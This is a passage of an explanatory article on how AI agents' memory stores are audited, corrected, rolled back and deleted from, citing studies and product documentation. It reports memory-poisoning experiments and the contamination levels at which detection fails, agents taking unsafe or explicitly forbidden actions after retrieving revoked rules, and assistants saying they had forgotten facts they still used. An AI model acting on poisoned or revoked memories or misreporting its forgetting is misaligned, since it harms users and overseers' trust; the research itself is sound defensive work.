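The zeros depend on giving the causal score a weight of 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of the attacks still worked across the three models tested. Tan and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of tasks to choose the weight, so 0.6 may suit these tests unusually well. Their tables also show two different figures, 10% and 0%, for the same DeepSeek result on the questions.

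The method fails when bad entries are common. It worked when a fifth of the question agent's entries were planted, but when a quarter were planted, 40% to 70% of the attacks succeeded. For the shopping agent, the method stopped working somewhere between 15% and 24%. When several entries support the same behaviour, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a causal score of zero. Honest mistakes can go undetected for the same reason. If the store contains both the bakery lesson and a later one, "On Fridays, order from the café," the agent still goes to the café when the program removes only one of them.

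Ordinary bad lessons would be harder to find than these results suggest. The harm score in the tests recognised exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, but an ordinary bad lesson might only lead to something like an expensive lunch, which is no clear sign of a bad memory. The conflict score measures how much lessons disagree, not which one is correct. In a store with five copies of IBM's faulty pagination lesson and one repaired version, the repaired version would have the most conflicts and look the most suspicious.

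### Keeping the evidence behind a score

Suppose a lesson has helped in five runs and hurt in five. A program that stores one confidence score might record 0.5. If all five failures fell on public holidays, the lesson only needs an exception for holidays, but if they follow no pattern, the program should probably retire it. The score is the same in both cases, so someone who has only the score can't tell whether to add the exception or retire the lesson.

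*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "insight governance" for managing lessons after a model has written them, and argues that most research has focused on writing them. In the paper's system, each lesson has a log that records the cases in which the program evaluated it, whether it helped or hurt, and under what conditions. The program can add to the log but never overwrites it.

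Three model calls maintain the store. A critic compares the agent's reasoning with and without the lessons on cases whose outcome is known. A proposer adds the critic's findings to the logs and suggests new lessons for errors that no existing lesson covers. A curator retires lessons with consistently bad records and writes higher-level guidance on which lessons take priority, what to do when they conflict, and when to use no lessons at all. A retired lesson no longer reaches the agent, but it stays in the store with its log so that the proposer can avoid suggesting it again. In principle, the lesson could also return if conditions changed, though the paper reports no case of this.

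The team tested the system on share prices, where a rule that works one year may fail the next. The agent looked at 20 days of prices for one of five large American companies and predicted which way the price would move over the next five days. It learned from 2013 to 2016 prices and was tested on 2017 prices.

| Memory | Correct direction (%) |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 51.2 |
| All lessons, never evaluated | 46.3 |
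| Importance scores, with lessons rewritten in place | 51.1 |
| Full system | 56.5 |

The drop to 46.3% fits the other evidence that piling up unchecked lessons does harm. The gain to 56.5% is harder to attribute to the logs, because the full system differs from the version with scores in several ways, including the critic and the higher-level guidance. Cui and colleagues ran each version five times, but always on the same five companies in the same year. The market was mostly rising, and they don't report how an agent that always predicted a rise would have done.

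### Dreaming

Anthropic's "dreaming" feature revises a whole memory store at once instead of judging one lesson at a time. Anthropic announced it on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), and still labels it a research preview. According to Anthropic's documentation page, *Dreams*, a developer selects an existing store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. A Claude model reads them and writes a second store, in which it merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

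The model writes a new store and never changes the original. The developer can review the new store and then either attach it to future sessions or discard it, so the whole store starts out in the proposed state. The developer can also watch the model's session as it works and read the transcript afterwards.

The documentation doesn't describe any trial of the new lessons on actual tasks, so the testing is left to the developer. "Latest value" is a sensible rule for a changed preference but, like Cloudflare's topic keys, it can replace a procedure with a worse one. If a store contains the bakery lesson, the transcripts of eleven successful Fridays at the café won't contradict it.

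Access to the transcripts is an advantage, though. In the puzzle tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, lessons held up when they were written from all the solutions at once, but not when they were rewritten one puzzle at a time. A developer who runs each week's dream on the previous dream's output would be closer to the second case.

*MEMOIR* describes a more cautious way to merge entries. The program replaces a group of entries with merged text only if that text is short enough and passes two checks. It accepts only an explicit yes from the model doing the checking, and if the answer is garbled, it keeps the originals.

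### Going back to a snapshot

When nobody can tell which entries are bad, the remaining option is to replace the whole store with a snapshot, a complete copy saved earlier. Tan and colleagues suggest this for stores too contaminated for their ranking to work. It requires only knowing a date before which the store was sound, so it works without a record of how one entry led to another.

Restoring a snapshot also erases everything the agent has learned since it was taken. Suppose someone discovers the bakery mistake on 19 June, eleven weeks after the agent made it, and restores the snapshot from 2 April. If the agent had written ten good lessons a week, the office loses about 110 of them to remove one bad lesson and its descendants. The program could recreate some of the good lessons from the saved trajectories, as long as it can skip the runs in which the agent had read the bad one.

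Rollback can also bring back things that people wanted gone. If Dana asked for her diagnosis to be deleted in May, the April snapshot still contains it. Lin and colleagues therefore require the program to apply current deletions and access rules to whatever it restores. If $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the time of the snapshot and $P_t$ applies the deletions and access rules in force at the later time $t$, the restored memory should be

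$$M_{\text{restored}} = P_t(M_{t_0})$$

They also describe a more selective repair, which traces how each memory affected later actions, keeps what has independent support and recomputes only the affected steps. In tests, it improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some faults came back. Neither method undoes what the agent has already done outside the memory store, so neither recovers the money paid to the café for the eleven lunches.

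### Which mistake costs more

A strict gate keeps out useful lessons as well as bad ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines admission precision as the share of stored items that are correct, and admission recall as the share of correct candidates that the gate admits. A gate could get very high precision by admitting only a few obvious facts, but the agent would hardly improve.

The right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that a lesson is harmful, $H$ the cost of using it if it is, and $B$ the benefit of using it if it isn't. Quarantine is then worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)B$, or

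$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

In the Anti-Persistence paper's test on 30 AppWorld tasks, correct lessons helped the agent complete about five more tasks, while wrong ones led it to complete about one fewer. With those values, a program should quarantine a lesson only if it is more than 83% likely to be wrong. This was one small test in a simulation, where the agent could do no lasting damage. If a lesson affects payments and a mistake costs twenty times what the lesson saves, the threshold falls to about 5%.

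A single threshold for the whole store is therefore a poor choice. Agents can start using a lesson about sorting search results on little evidence, but a lesson that changes who receives money should wait for a direct test or a person's approval. A harmful lesson that passes the threshold does damage each time an agent retrieves it and can spread into new lessons, while agents go without a wrongly quarantined lesson only until its next test, provided that someone has scheduled one.

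## How people correct a lesson and make the correction hold

Quarantining the bakery lesson stops the damage but leaves the agent with no advice about Friday lunches, so someone has to write a true lesson to replace it. First, someone has to notice the mistake. In June the office manager asks why lunch costs more than it did last year. She opens the trajectory of the latest Friday order and finds the bakery lesson in the agent's input. The source record shows that the agent wrote it on Good Friday. She calls the bakery and learns that it closes on public holidays but takes orders on all other Fridays.

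The lesson is therefore false, so she replaces it with "Order from the bakery on Fridays. On public holidays it is closed, so use the café." The shorter correction, "The bakery takes orders on Fridays," would also be wrong. On the next public holiday that falls on a Friday, the order form would return the same error, and the agent might write the old lesson again.

If the lesson had only been too broad, like IBM's pagination lesson, she would have kept it and added the missing condition, because deleting it would have lost something true. Adding a condition to a false lesson leaves the false part in place.

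She then marks the old lesson as superseded and notes why, so that anyone who later sees the same error message knows someone has already investigated it. Finally, she asks the agent to prepare two orders without sending them, one for an ordinary Friday and one for a public holiday. These trials show whether the agent retrieves the new lesson and opens the right form. If the agent still goes to the café on the ordinary Friday, the store probably contains another copy of the old advice.

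### An order count that looked too high

*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a post by the database software vendor Snowflake, describes a similar correction in a demonstration system. The agent answers questions about a retailer's sales by writing database queries. Its developers deliberately left out three rules: revenue means net revenue, the fiscal year starts in February, and orders marked INTERNAL are tests.

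A user asked how many orders there had been in 2025. The agent answered 11,450 because it had counted 559 test orders. The correct number was 10,891. The user clicked the thumbs-down button and wrote, "Order count looks too high."

That comment doesn't identify the error, but the program had linked it to the full record of the answer, including the question, the database query and the result. A language model read both and flagged test orders as a possible cause. Neither text showed whether the company wanted to count them, so the model drafted a question for a person about whether the count should exclude certain channels. The person responsible for the sales data answered that INTERNAL orders were tests and approved a lesson to exclude them from all metrics. When a different user later asked about the first half of 2026, the agent retrieved the lesson and correctly answered 5,451. Without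 the lesson, it answered 5,734.

With three such lessons, the agent's accuracy on 33 new questions rose from 48% to 100%. The demonstration was small and synthetic, and Snowflake was promoting its own product. The developers removed three rules and then supplied them again, so the result shows that the method works when a few clear rules are all that's missing. Snowflake doesn't mention testing questions to which a lesson should *not* apply. "All metrics" may well be too broad, since an engineer who asks how many test orders went through last week could be told there were none.

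The demonstration also depends on the user noticing an error of about 5%. Someone without a rough idea of the right total would probably have accepted the number.

### Editing, telling and approving

The office manager edited the lesson herself, which gave her full control over the wording. If the store is a folder of files with a saved history, she can also see what changed and undo it. But she has to find the right entry and every other entry that repeats it. If the program searches by embedding, it also has to recompute the embedding of the edited text, or the search will keep using the old one.

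It would be easier to tell the agent, "The bakery was only closed for Good Friday." A model then has to work out which entry she means and how to change it. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab that accepts corrections like this in two ways. The first is explicit feedback, where the user addresses the memory system directly. A model reads the correction, the surrounding conversation and the memories found by a first search, and it can search once more if those aren't enough. It then adds, updates or deletes a memory, or does nothing.

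With implicit feedback, the user only corrects the agent's work, for example by saying, "Not the café again." A separate process later searches the conversation for such remarks and sorts them by how long they should apply. It doesn't store a correction that applies only to the current task, but it may use one to remove a memory in which an earlier one-off request was wrongly recorded as a rule. If a correction applies only in a certain kind of situation, the process stores that condition with it. It stores lasting facts and preferences without a condition.

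An agent can cause problems by confusing one-time requests with standing rules. Suppose a visiting client can't eat gluten and the user says, "Make everything gluten-free today." An agent that stores this as a standing rule will order twelve gluten-free lunches every week. Treating a lasting correction as a one-time request does less harm, but the user has to keep repeating it.

Ai proposes that a program should apply each correction at the narrowest scope that explains it. A correction would first apply to one session, and would extend to everything the user does, or to a group of users, only after repeated and independent evidence. He offers this as a conjecture to test. The rule would prevent the gluten-free mistake, but users would have to repeat themselves more often.

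The evidence for MindMemOS's feedback feature is a single example from a benchmark on user preferences. A user wanted company on a Saturday afternoon without draining her energy. The agent predicted from its original memories that she would choose board games with two or three friends. The feedback step then added more specific memories about how she likes to plan her social life, and the agent correctly chose coffee and a look round a thrift shop with one friend. Liang and colleagues point out that one case doesn't establish a general gain. They give no figures on how often the model sorts corrections correctly.

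A reviewer who approves lessons before they are stored, as in Snowflake's demonstration, can catch a misread correction before any agent acts on it. But reviewing takes work, and the agent keeps giving the wrong count until someone approves the lesson. Telling the agent is usually enough for a lunch preference. Waiting for approval makes more sense for a rule about how a company counts its orders, because it affects everyone who reads the figures.

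### What users of the main products can change

The large chat assistants combine these methods in different ways. The table is based on the companies' instructions: OpenAI's for ChatGPT, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and Microsoft's for Copilot. Google's instructions date from August 2026, and the others from October and November 2026. Some controls depend on the user's plan or region.

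| Product | What users can see | How they can correct it | How they can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, saved memories, and some of the sources behind an answer | Correct the summary, edit a saved memory, or say so in a chat | Delete a saved memory, or delete what the summary shows and turn memory off |
| Claude | A list of topics, each of which they can open | Edit a topic, or say so in a chat | Delete one topic or reset everything |
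| Gemini | Each item they asked it to save | Edit the item | Delete the item |
| Microsoft Copilot | A list of saved memories | The instructions list no edit button | Delete one memory or all of them |

ChatGPT may show which past chats, files or emails contributed to an answer, and users can sometimes correct a saved memory from there. The list helps them find the memory responsible for a mistake, although it may be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but it doesn't delete the source.

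When a user edits a topic in Claude's memory, the edit applies to every conversation from then on, while a correction made in a chat applies from the next conversation. Users can also pause Claude's memory, which keeps everything stored but stops Claude from using it or adding to it.

Gemini usually labels answers that use saved information, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. Information from connected apps such as Gmail is harder to remove. According to instructions from March 2026, when only paying users in the United States had this feature, the user has to delete every chat containing the information and also disconnect the app. Google says that if the user does only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in the remaining chats or the connected app.

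Copilot asks before it saves something that seems important, but it merges related memories and updates outdated ones by itself. When Microsoft announced the feature, it promised that users could edit memories, but its current instructions mention only deleting them. To change a memory's wording, a user can delete it and tell Copilot the right version. Turning memory off doesn't delete saved memories, which Microsoft keeps until the user removes them.

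A summary is harder to correct than a list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes having used the explicit list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change to a summary disruptive. This is one person's complaint, but each list entry is a separate sentence that the user can check, while ChatGPT continually updates the summary. A user who corrects a sentence in the summary may therefore have to check later that the correction is still there.

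The instructions explain what users can do. They don't reveal how often users notice a wrong memory or manage to fix it.

### The old rule at the top of the search results

If a store keeps superseded entries as history, it contains both the office manager's old lesson and her new one, so her correction holds only if the search leaves out the old one. Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested whether five memory systems leave out superseded entries in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026): Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), Mem0, LangMem and cognee.

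In eight of the nine scenarios they wrote, an old rule permits something harmful and a new rule forbids it. For example, the old rule might let a single reviewer approve a software release, let staff send personal data to outside companies, or tell them to delete all backups after a suspected break-in. In the ninth, the old entry is a direct instruction to grant someone access.

In each trial, the program searched the store with an ordinary question about the subject and gave the results to an agent, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of nine models went through each scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per memory system and setting.

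The team loaded the rules in two ways. In the first, it wrote both rules in the store's own format and marked the old one as revoked if the store had a way to do so. In the second, it gave the store ordinary text describing the change and relied on the store to detect that the old rule no longer applied. Across all the systems, there were three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
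| The store never records that the old rule is revoked | cognee, LangMem and Mem0, when given ordinary text |
| The store records it but doesn't show the mark to the application | Zep |
| The store shows the mark, but the search returns the old rule anyway | Graphiti, and Mem0 with its usual filter switched off |

When given ordinary text, cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both the old and the new rule and never marked the old one as revoked. Graphiti marked the old rule as revoked in four of the nine scenarios, and Zep did so in six. Applications built on Zep can't use those marks because Zep never returns them.

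When the marks were in place, Graphiti and Mem0 returned both rules in every scenario and ranked the revoked one first. Agents then took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials with Graphiti (44.2%) and 341 of 810 with Mem0 (42.1%).

Mem0 returned the old rule only because the team had switched off a filter that is on by default. With the filter on, the same data led to no unsafe actions. LangMem and cognee had deleted the revoked rules, so they returned none in this test. The abstract's claim that "no system enforces revocation by default" is therefore too strong. The paper's conclusion makes the narrower claim that none of the five systems enforces revocation in every case.

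The search was also almost certain to return the old rule, because each scenario contained only two to four facts and the search was normally set to return ten results. In a store with thousands of entries, the old rule might not rank in the top ten. The small number of facts doesn't explain as well why the old rule ranked first. Shen and colleagues suggest that old rules scored higher because their wording was more absolute. But they wrote the rules themselves, so the pattern may not hold in other stores.

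The agents had little information to work with, since they received the two rules as plain sentences without dates or marks. Every model took the unsafe action in some trials, from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 took it in 33%. The more capable models as a group were no safer than the others.

In five scenarios the agent's instructions explicitly forbade the unsafe action, and agents took it in 12.9% of those trials. Most of the violations came from the scenario about deleting backups. In the four scenarios without such a prohibition, agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials. The prohibition doesn't explain all of the difference, because models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions, such as deleting audit logs, even when they aren't forbidden.

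The team also tried several defences on Graphiti and the unfiltered version of Mem0.

| Defence | Unsafe actions (% of 1,620 trials) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1 |
| Telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2 |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1 |
| Leaving marked rules out of the search results | 0 |

The instruction to disregard superseded facts did little because nothing in the agent's input identified which fact was superseded. The check on the chosen action did better, but the team gave it the text of the revoked rules, which no real system would have.

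### A guard between the agent and the store

Leaving out marked rules works only if the store returns the marks. For stores that don't, Shen and colleagues wrote a guard, a program that inspects search results before the agent reads them. It first withholds every record marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining records in pairs to find contradictions. If $W(x)$ is the set of meaningful words in record $x$, the guard treats records $x$ and $y$ as being about the same subject when

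$$\frac{|W(x)\cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|,\,|W(y)|)} \ge 0.45$$

The guard treats two records on the same subject as conflicting if they contain opposite words, both mention quantities but share none, or have different numbers of negations. It withholds the older record without deleting it from the store and reports why, so the application can still show the record to a person.

The guard would correctly withhold the older of "The bakery takes no orders on Fridays" and "The bakery takes orders on Fridays except public holidays". The two share all four meaningful words of the shorter sentence, and only the first contains "no". But the guard would also find a conflict between "The café takes no orders on Sundays" and "The café takes orders on Saturdays", although both can be true. These share three of four meaningful words, and again only the first contains "no".

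If the guard can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results to decide. With a store that returned no dates, that version withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100%.

Where the stores returned their marks, the guard and the simpler filter both reduced unsafe actions to zero, since they read the same mark. In the harder test, with ordinary text, the guard prevented all unsafe actions with Mem0, while the simpler filter had let through 5 or 24 of 810, depending on the setting. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315. Zep splits a rule into several pieces and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught just 4 of the 14 revoked pieces.

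Agents took more unsafe actions with the guard than with no defence when they used Graphiti (83 against 81) or cognee (53 against 44). The guard sometimes withholds facts that are still true, and it withheld 22 of 132 current records, or one in six, across all the tests with ordinary text. A developer whose store returns reliable marks is therefore better off using the marks alone.

### Decisions made under the old rule

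Removing an old rule from the search results doesn't remove what agents wrote while they were following it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by storing each unsafe decision as an ordinary record, then giving a related task to a new agent. Even with the revoked rule filtered out, the new agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs. Two tasks later, the figure was 83.1%. The filter didn't remove the recorded decision because nobody had revoked it.

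This was close to a worst case, because the team wrote the decisions directly into the store. When the team used Graphiti's usual process for taking in text, it kept only 43 of the 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. With the filter on, later agents then took the unsafe action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

Adding a second agent as a reviewer helped little. The reviewer searched the same store with its own question and didn't see the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action and recorded it, the reviewer also chose it in 341 of 354 runs. Without that record, the reviewer still chose it in 294 of 360 runs, because its search also returned the revoked rule. Filtering the search results for every agent reduced the number to zero.

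The team also tested agents with imitation tools. Agents with the old rule in their input used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. The filter and the guard each reduced this to 8. Blocking dangerous commands at the tool itself left the number at 62, because the old rule permitted actions that weren't on the list of dangerous commands.

### When the correction itself is wrong

A store that reliably hides superseded entries can make bad corrections hold as well as good ones. In one test of MindMemOS, a benchmark first supplied the true claim that the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin*, and later the false claim that he is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon. With both claims in its input, the agent gave the true answer. The memory system then tidied its store, archiving the older claim and linking the newer one to it as its replacement. From then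 on, the agent gave the false answer.

The benchmark counts this as a success because it defines the latest statement as correct. In an office, the same process would let one mistaken colleague replace a true lesson, and the agent would no longer have any record that contradicts him. Keeping the old version and the reason for the change lets someone else notice the mistake and reverse it. A correction also needs its own evidence, such as the call to the bakery, because people misremember too.

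An approval step adds a second check, but reviewers have limited time. Reading IBM's 290 lessons at two minutes each would take almost ten hours. Running automatic trials first would help. The trials Tang and colleagues reported would have cut a reviewer's reading by nearly three quarters.

Snowflake's method takes even less of the reviewer's time, because the reviewer sees a lesson only after a user complains. But a lesson like the bakery's, which causes no visible failure, might never come up for review. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also found that links to sources don't necessarily lead a hurried reviewer to correct more.

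### Who may change a shared memory

The chat assistants avoid many disputes by giving each person a separate memory. On Claude's plans for organisations, owners can switch memory off for everyone but can't read or edit a member's memories, and Anthropic doesn't log members' edits. According to Microsoft, an administrator can likewise stop Copilot from using saved memories, but the memories remain until the user deletes them. These rules protect privacy, but in a store shared by a whole team, unlogged edits would prevent anyone from finding out who had changed a lesson or why.

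A shared store also needs a way to settle disagreements. LEDGER treats all user messages as equally reliable, so if two colleagues disagree, the agent accepts the more recent message. Snowflake's demonstration leaves the decision to the person responsible for the data. That person can be wrong or unavailable, but the other users know whom to ask.

One possible compromise is to let anyone on the team quarantine a lesson but let only its owner approve a replacement. Quarantine is easy to reverse, so a mistaken quarantine does little harm for most lessons. It can do more harm when the lesson restrains the agent. For example, if a lesson requires two people to approve every software release, a colleague in a hurry could quarantine it and release the software alone. When someone reports a problem with a rule like that, the system should alert the owner and leave the rule in force until the owner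 decides.

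## Deleting a memory and everything derived from it

Someone who asks for a memory to be deleted wants nothing of it to remain, including the old version that a correction could keep as history. In May, Dana learns that the office assistant has a note about her coeliac disease and asks her employer to delete it. The office manager finds the note in the trajectory of the first Friday's order and deletes it. By then, the memory program may have copied it to many other places.

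| Copy | Where it comes from | Why deleting the note misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted fact | A model read the order and stored "Dana has coeliac disease" | It is a separate entry |
| Summary | A model summarised the week's orders | It may use different words |
| Merged lesson | A model combined advice about Dana's lunch with two other lessons | It has a new identifier |
| Search index | The program computed an embedding of each entry | Some indexes only mark an embedding as deleted |
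| History table | The program recorded every change to the store | It keeps the text from before each change |
| Database file | The database frees space without overwriting it | The old text stays until new data replaces it |
| Logs and backups | Other programs copied the store or the model's input | The delete command doesn't reach them |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found copies like these in Mem0. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, including a door code, and Mem0 wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about the secrets and deleted the three they found. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk. Mem0's delete function writes the text of each deleted memory into a history table, and the search index's database file still contained the secrets too.

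Embeddings need deleting too, because a program can recover much of the original text from them. If the agent is mid-task, the detail may also be in its current plan or in cached data. Lin and colleagues note that some newer deletion tests check both.

### Hiding an item doesn't delete it

Some products respond to a request to forget by lowering an item's rank, as the VS Code agent does with memories in the cloud. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of deletion as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure." If the program retrieves ten items, the one ranked eleventh stays out of the model's input, but a differently worded request or the deletion of a higher-ranked item can bring it back. Hiding an item is right for a revoked rule that people still want as history, but someone who copies the database can still read it.

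A model's assurance that it has forgotten something is even less reliable. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example from each of three chat assistants. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, but ChatGPT used it in its next answer. Copilot replied that it would not retain a detail, and the user also deleted it from Copilot's saved memories, but Copilot then referred to it because it was still in the chat history. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's earlier replies still revealed where the user lived. These examples don't show how often such failures happen.

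When a model writes that it has forgotten something, nothing changes in the store unless a program also deletes the entry. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, gpt-5-nano had the whole conversation in its input. It answered 89% of questions about certain facts correctly before the user asked it to forget them, and 95% afterwards. Accuracy may have risen because each request to forget a fact repeated it, closer to the question. The model could not remove text from its input in this test, so it could at most have declined to use what it read.

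### Following a message into later replies

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages were in the model's input for each reply. In her example, message 1 is "I live in Paris", and the user writes the odd-numbered messages while the model writes the even-numbered ones.

| Reply | Messages in the model's input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 |

Replies 2, 4 and 8 could contain information from message 1. Reply 2 repeats the city's name. A reader could deduce the city from replies 4 and 8, but a search for "Paris" would miss both. If the user deletes message 1, DeLLM also deletes these three replies and keeps reply 6.

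The rule also covers indirect influence. The set of messages to delete along with message $m$ is

$$\text{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \text{context}(m')} \text{Dep}(m')$$

where $\text{context}(m')$ is the set of messages in the model's input when it wrote $m'$. This matters even for an assistant that reads only the last few messages. By the time it writes reply 8, message 1 may be out of its input, but reply 4 can still be there and carry the information forward.

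Under this rule, deleting one message can mean deleting every later reply, because chat assistants commonly include the previous exchange in the model's input, which links each reply to the one before it. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the user's new one.

In the main test, the user told the assistant ten facts about each of 100 invented people, then asked it to delete one fact per person. With DeLLM, accuracy on questions about the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 2% that the models scored by guessing. Accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%. Ordinary assistants with the full conversation still answered 96% or more of the questions about the deleted facts.

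Deleting every message that resembles the request is a poor substitute. When tested on 20 of these people, this method removed the facts as thoroughly as DeLLM only with a loose similarity threshold, and accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep then fell to 25.8%. With a stricter threshold, that accuracy was 86%, but the assistant could still answer 9% of the questions about the deleted facts.

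DeLLM also needs to identify the right messages to start from. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the program plans to delete, with the reason for each item, and asking for confirmation. Her definition of deletion also allows the program to mark messages as removed without erasing them, as long as the model never receives them again. That is enough to change the assistant's behaviour, but anyone with database access can still read the messages.

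### Deleting the summaries too

Researchers at the business software company Workday tested how thoroughly a program has to delete. For each test history, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in old conversations. (They are a different group from the one behind MemPrivacy.) They measured three things:

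- recall, the share of questions about the user that the agent answers correctly;
- extraction, the share of codes that the agent reveals when someone asks directly, asks what it remembers, or pretends to be a developer;
- residue, the share of codes that someone can still extract after a deletion.

They then compared five ways of handling a deletion request. The last column shows the residue for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, when the store also held short lists of key facts written from the conversations.

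| Deletion mode | Original messages | Summaries | Residue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21 |
| Originals only | Code removed | Unchanged | 21 |
| Rewrite | Code removed | Model writes them again from the cleaned text | 0 |
| Full purge | Code removed | Code removed, and empty entries dropped | 0 |
| Marker | "[REDACTED]" replaces the code | "[REDACTED]" replaces the code | 0 |

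For codes that had reached a summary, deleting only the original was therefore no better than doing nothing. When the program also treated the summaries, the residue fell to zero with all three methods. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results.

These zeros come from only 50 histories, and random codes are unusually easy to delete. A program can search every summary for "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", but a search for "coeliac" would miss "Dana can't eat ordinary bread." Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect paraphrases.

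They also found that storing key facts instead of full messages lowered extraction on Gemma from 73% to 29%, while recall fell only from 57% to 52%. This result probably overstates how well summaries protect real secrets, because a model listing key facts about a user is more likely to include a diagnosis than a random code.

### Destroying keys instead of copies

None of these methods can delete an item from a backup on a disk that nobody can rewrite. But if a program encrypts the item before storing it and later destroys the key, every copy becomes unreadable at once, including the backup.

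Giving each item its own key isn't enough, though. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, Alice tells her agent her new door code. The agent writes a fact and a daily summary from her message, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Destroying the key to Alice's message leaves the other three items readable under their own keys.

Their system, LinEra, makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of everything it came from. If $R$ is a master secret and $t$ is an item's label, the key of an original message $s$ is $k_s = F(R, t_s)$, and the key of a memory $d$ derived from items $p_1$ to $p_n$ is

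$$k_d = H(k_{p_1} \parallel \cdots \parallel k_{p_n} \parallel F(R, t_d))$$

The bars join the parts, and $F$ and $H$ are functions that nobody can feasibly run backwards. To forget Alice's message, the program replaces $R$ with a version that can compute every original message's key except that one. Without that key, it can't compute the keys to the fact or the summary, and without the summary's key it can't compute the key to the profile entry. The program doesn't have to find any of these items. Because each derived memory also has its own term $F(R, t_d)$, the program can forget a wrong fact without losing the message it came from.

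For this to work, LinEra has to track what each memory came from. Like DeLLM, it counts everything in the model's input as a source, whether or not the model seems to have used it.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B write memories from those conversations, and then asked each system to forget the secrets. Their simulated attacker had every file and all the current keys.

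| Method | Secrets the attacker learned something about |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| Linked keys, counting only the three most similar inputs as sources | 13 |
| Linked keys, counting every input as a source | 0 |

The third method revealed only the topic of a secret, such as the existence of a door code, and never the exact secret. It failed because a similarity score doesn't reliably show which inputs a model used.

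A mathematical proof supports the zero result, but only under certain conditions. The attacker must never obtain an old version of $R$, so a nightly backup that includes the master secret would defeat the scheme. The researchers suggest keeping $R$ in dedicated security hardware. LinEra also needs access to the model's full input. If a tool reads the memory by another route, LinEra can't trace what is derived from that read. It also can't erase copies that left the system before the deletion request, such as those in the model provider's logs.

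### What one deletion takes with it

Counting every input as a source makes deletion thorough but also destroys memories that have nothing to do with the request. If a memory has $f$ original messages behind it and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance that the memory survives is about

$$(1-p)^f$$

When users delete 1% of messages, a memory derived from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one derived from a hundred has a 37% chance. Ameur and colleagues compared a model that summarised whole sessions, using earlier summaries as part of its input, with one that extracted facts from four messages at a time. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones on questions whose evidence nobody had deleted.

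| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost when users delete 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after deletion | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the scores and took 19 minutes for the 169 affected sessions. Working from four messages at a time made deletion take much less work and also improved the answers. However, the model copied secrets word for word slightly more often, so deleting derived memories is even more important in a store that works this way.

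These tests used facts and summaries from conversations. Lessons from runs could be harder to delete in this way, because agents read them during later runs. Suppose someone asked to delete a run behind one of the high-support lessons that IBM's library adds to every task. The strict rule would require deleting the lesson, everything the agent wrote in later runs with that lesson in its input, and any lessons drawn from those runs. Anthropic's dreaming feature raises a similar problem. If the model has 100 transcripts in its input when it writes a new store, deleting one transcript would mean discarding and rewriting the whole store.

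### When other records imply the secret

Tracing derived copies doesn't help when someone can work out a secret from messages that weren't derived from the deleted one. Ohrimenko mentions a user who deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written about running beside the Seine. The user wrote both messages, so DeLLM has no link from one to the other.

Suppose the office is planning to merge with a company called Harlow. Someone tells the assistant about the merger and later asks it to forget. The store also contains four ordinary records.

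| Record | Text | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lunch for three visitors from Harlow, Project Birch | Harlow and Birch |
| 2 | Parking for Harlow, charged to Project Birch | Harlow and Birch |
| 3 | Law firm's invoice: merger advice, Project Birch | Birch and a merger |
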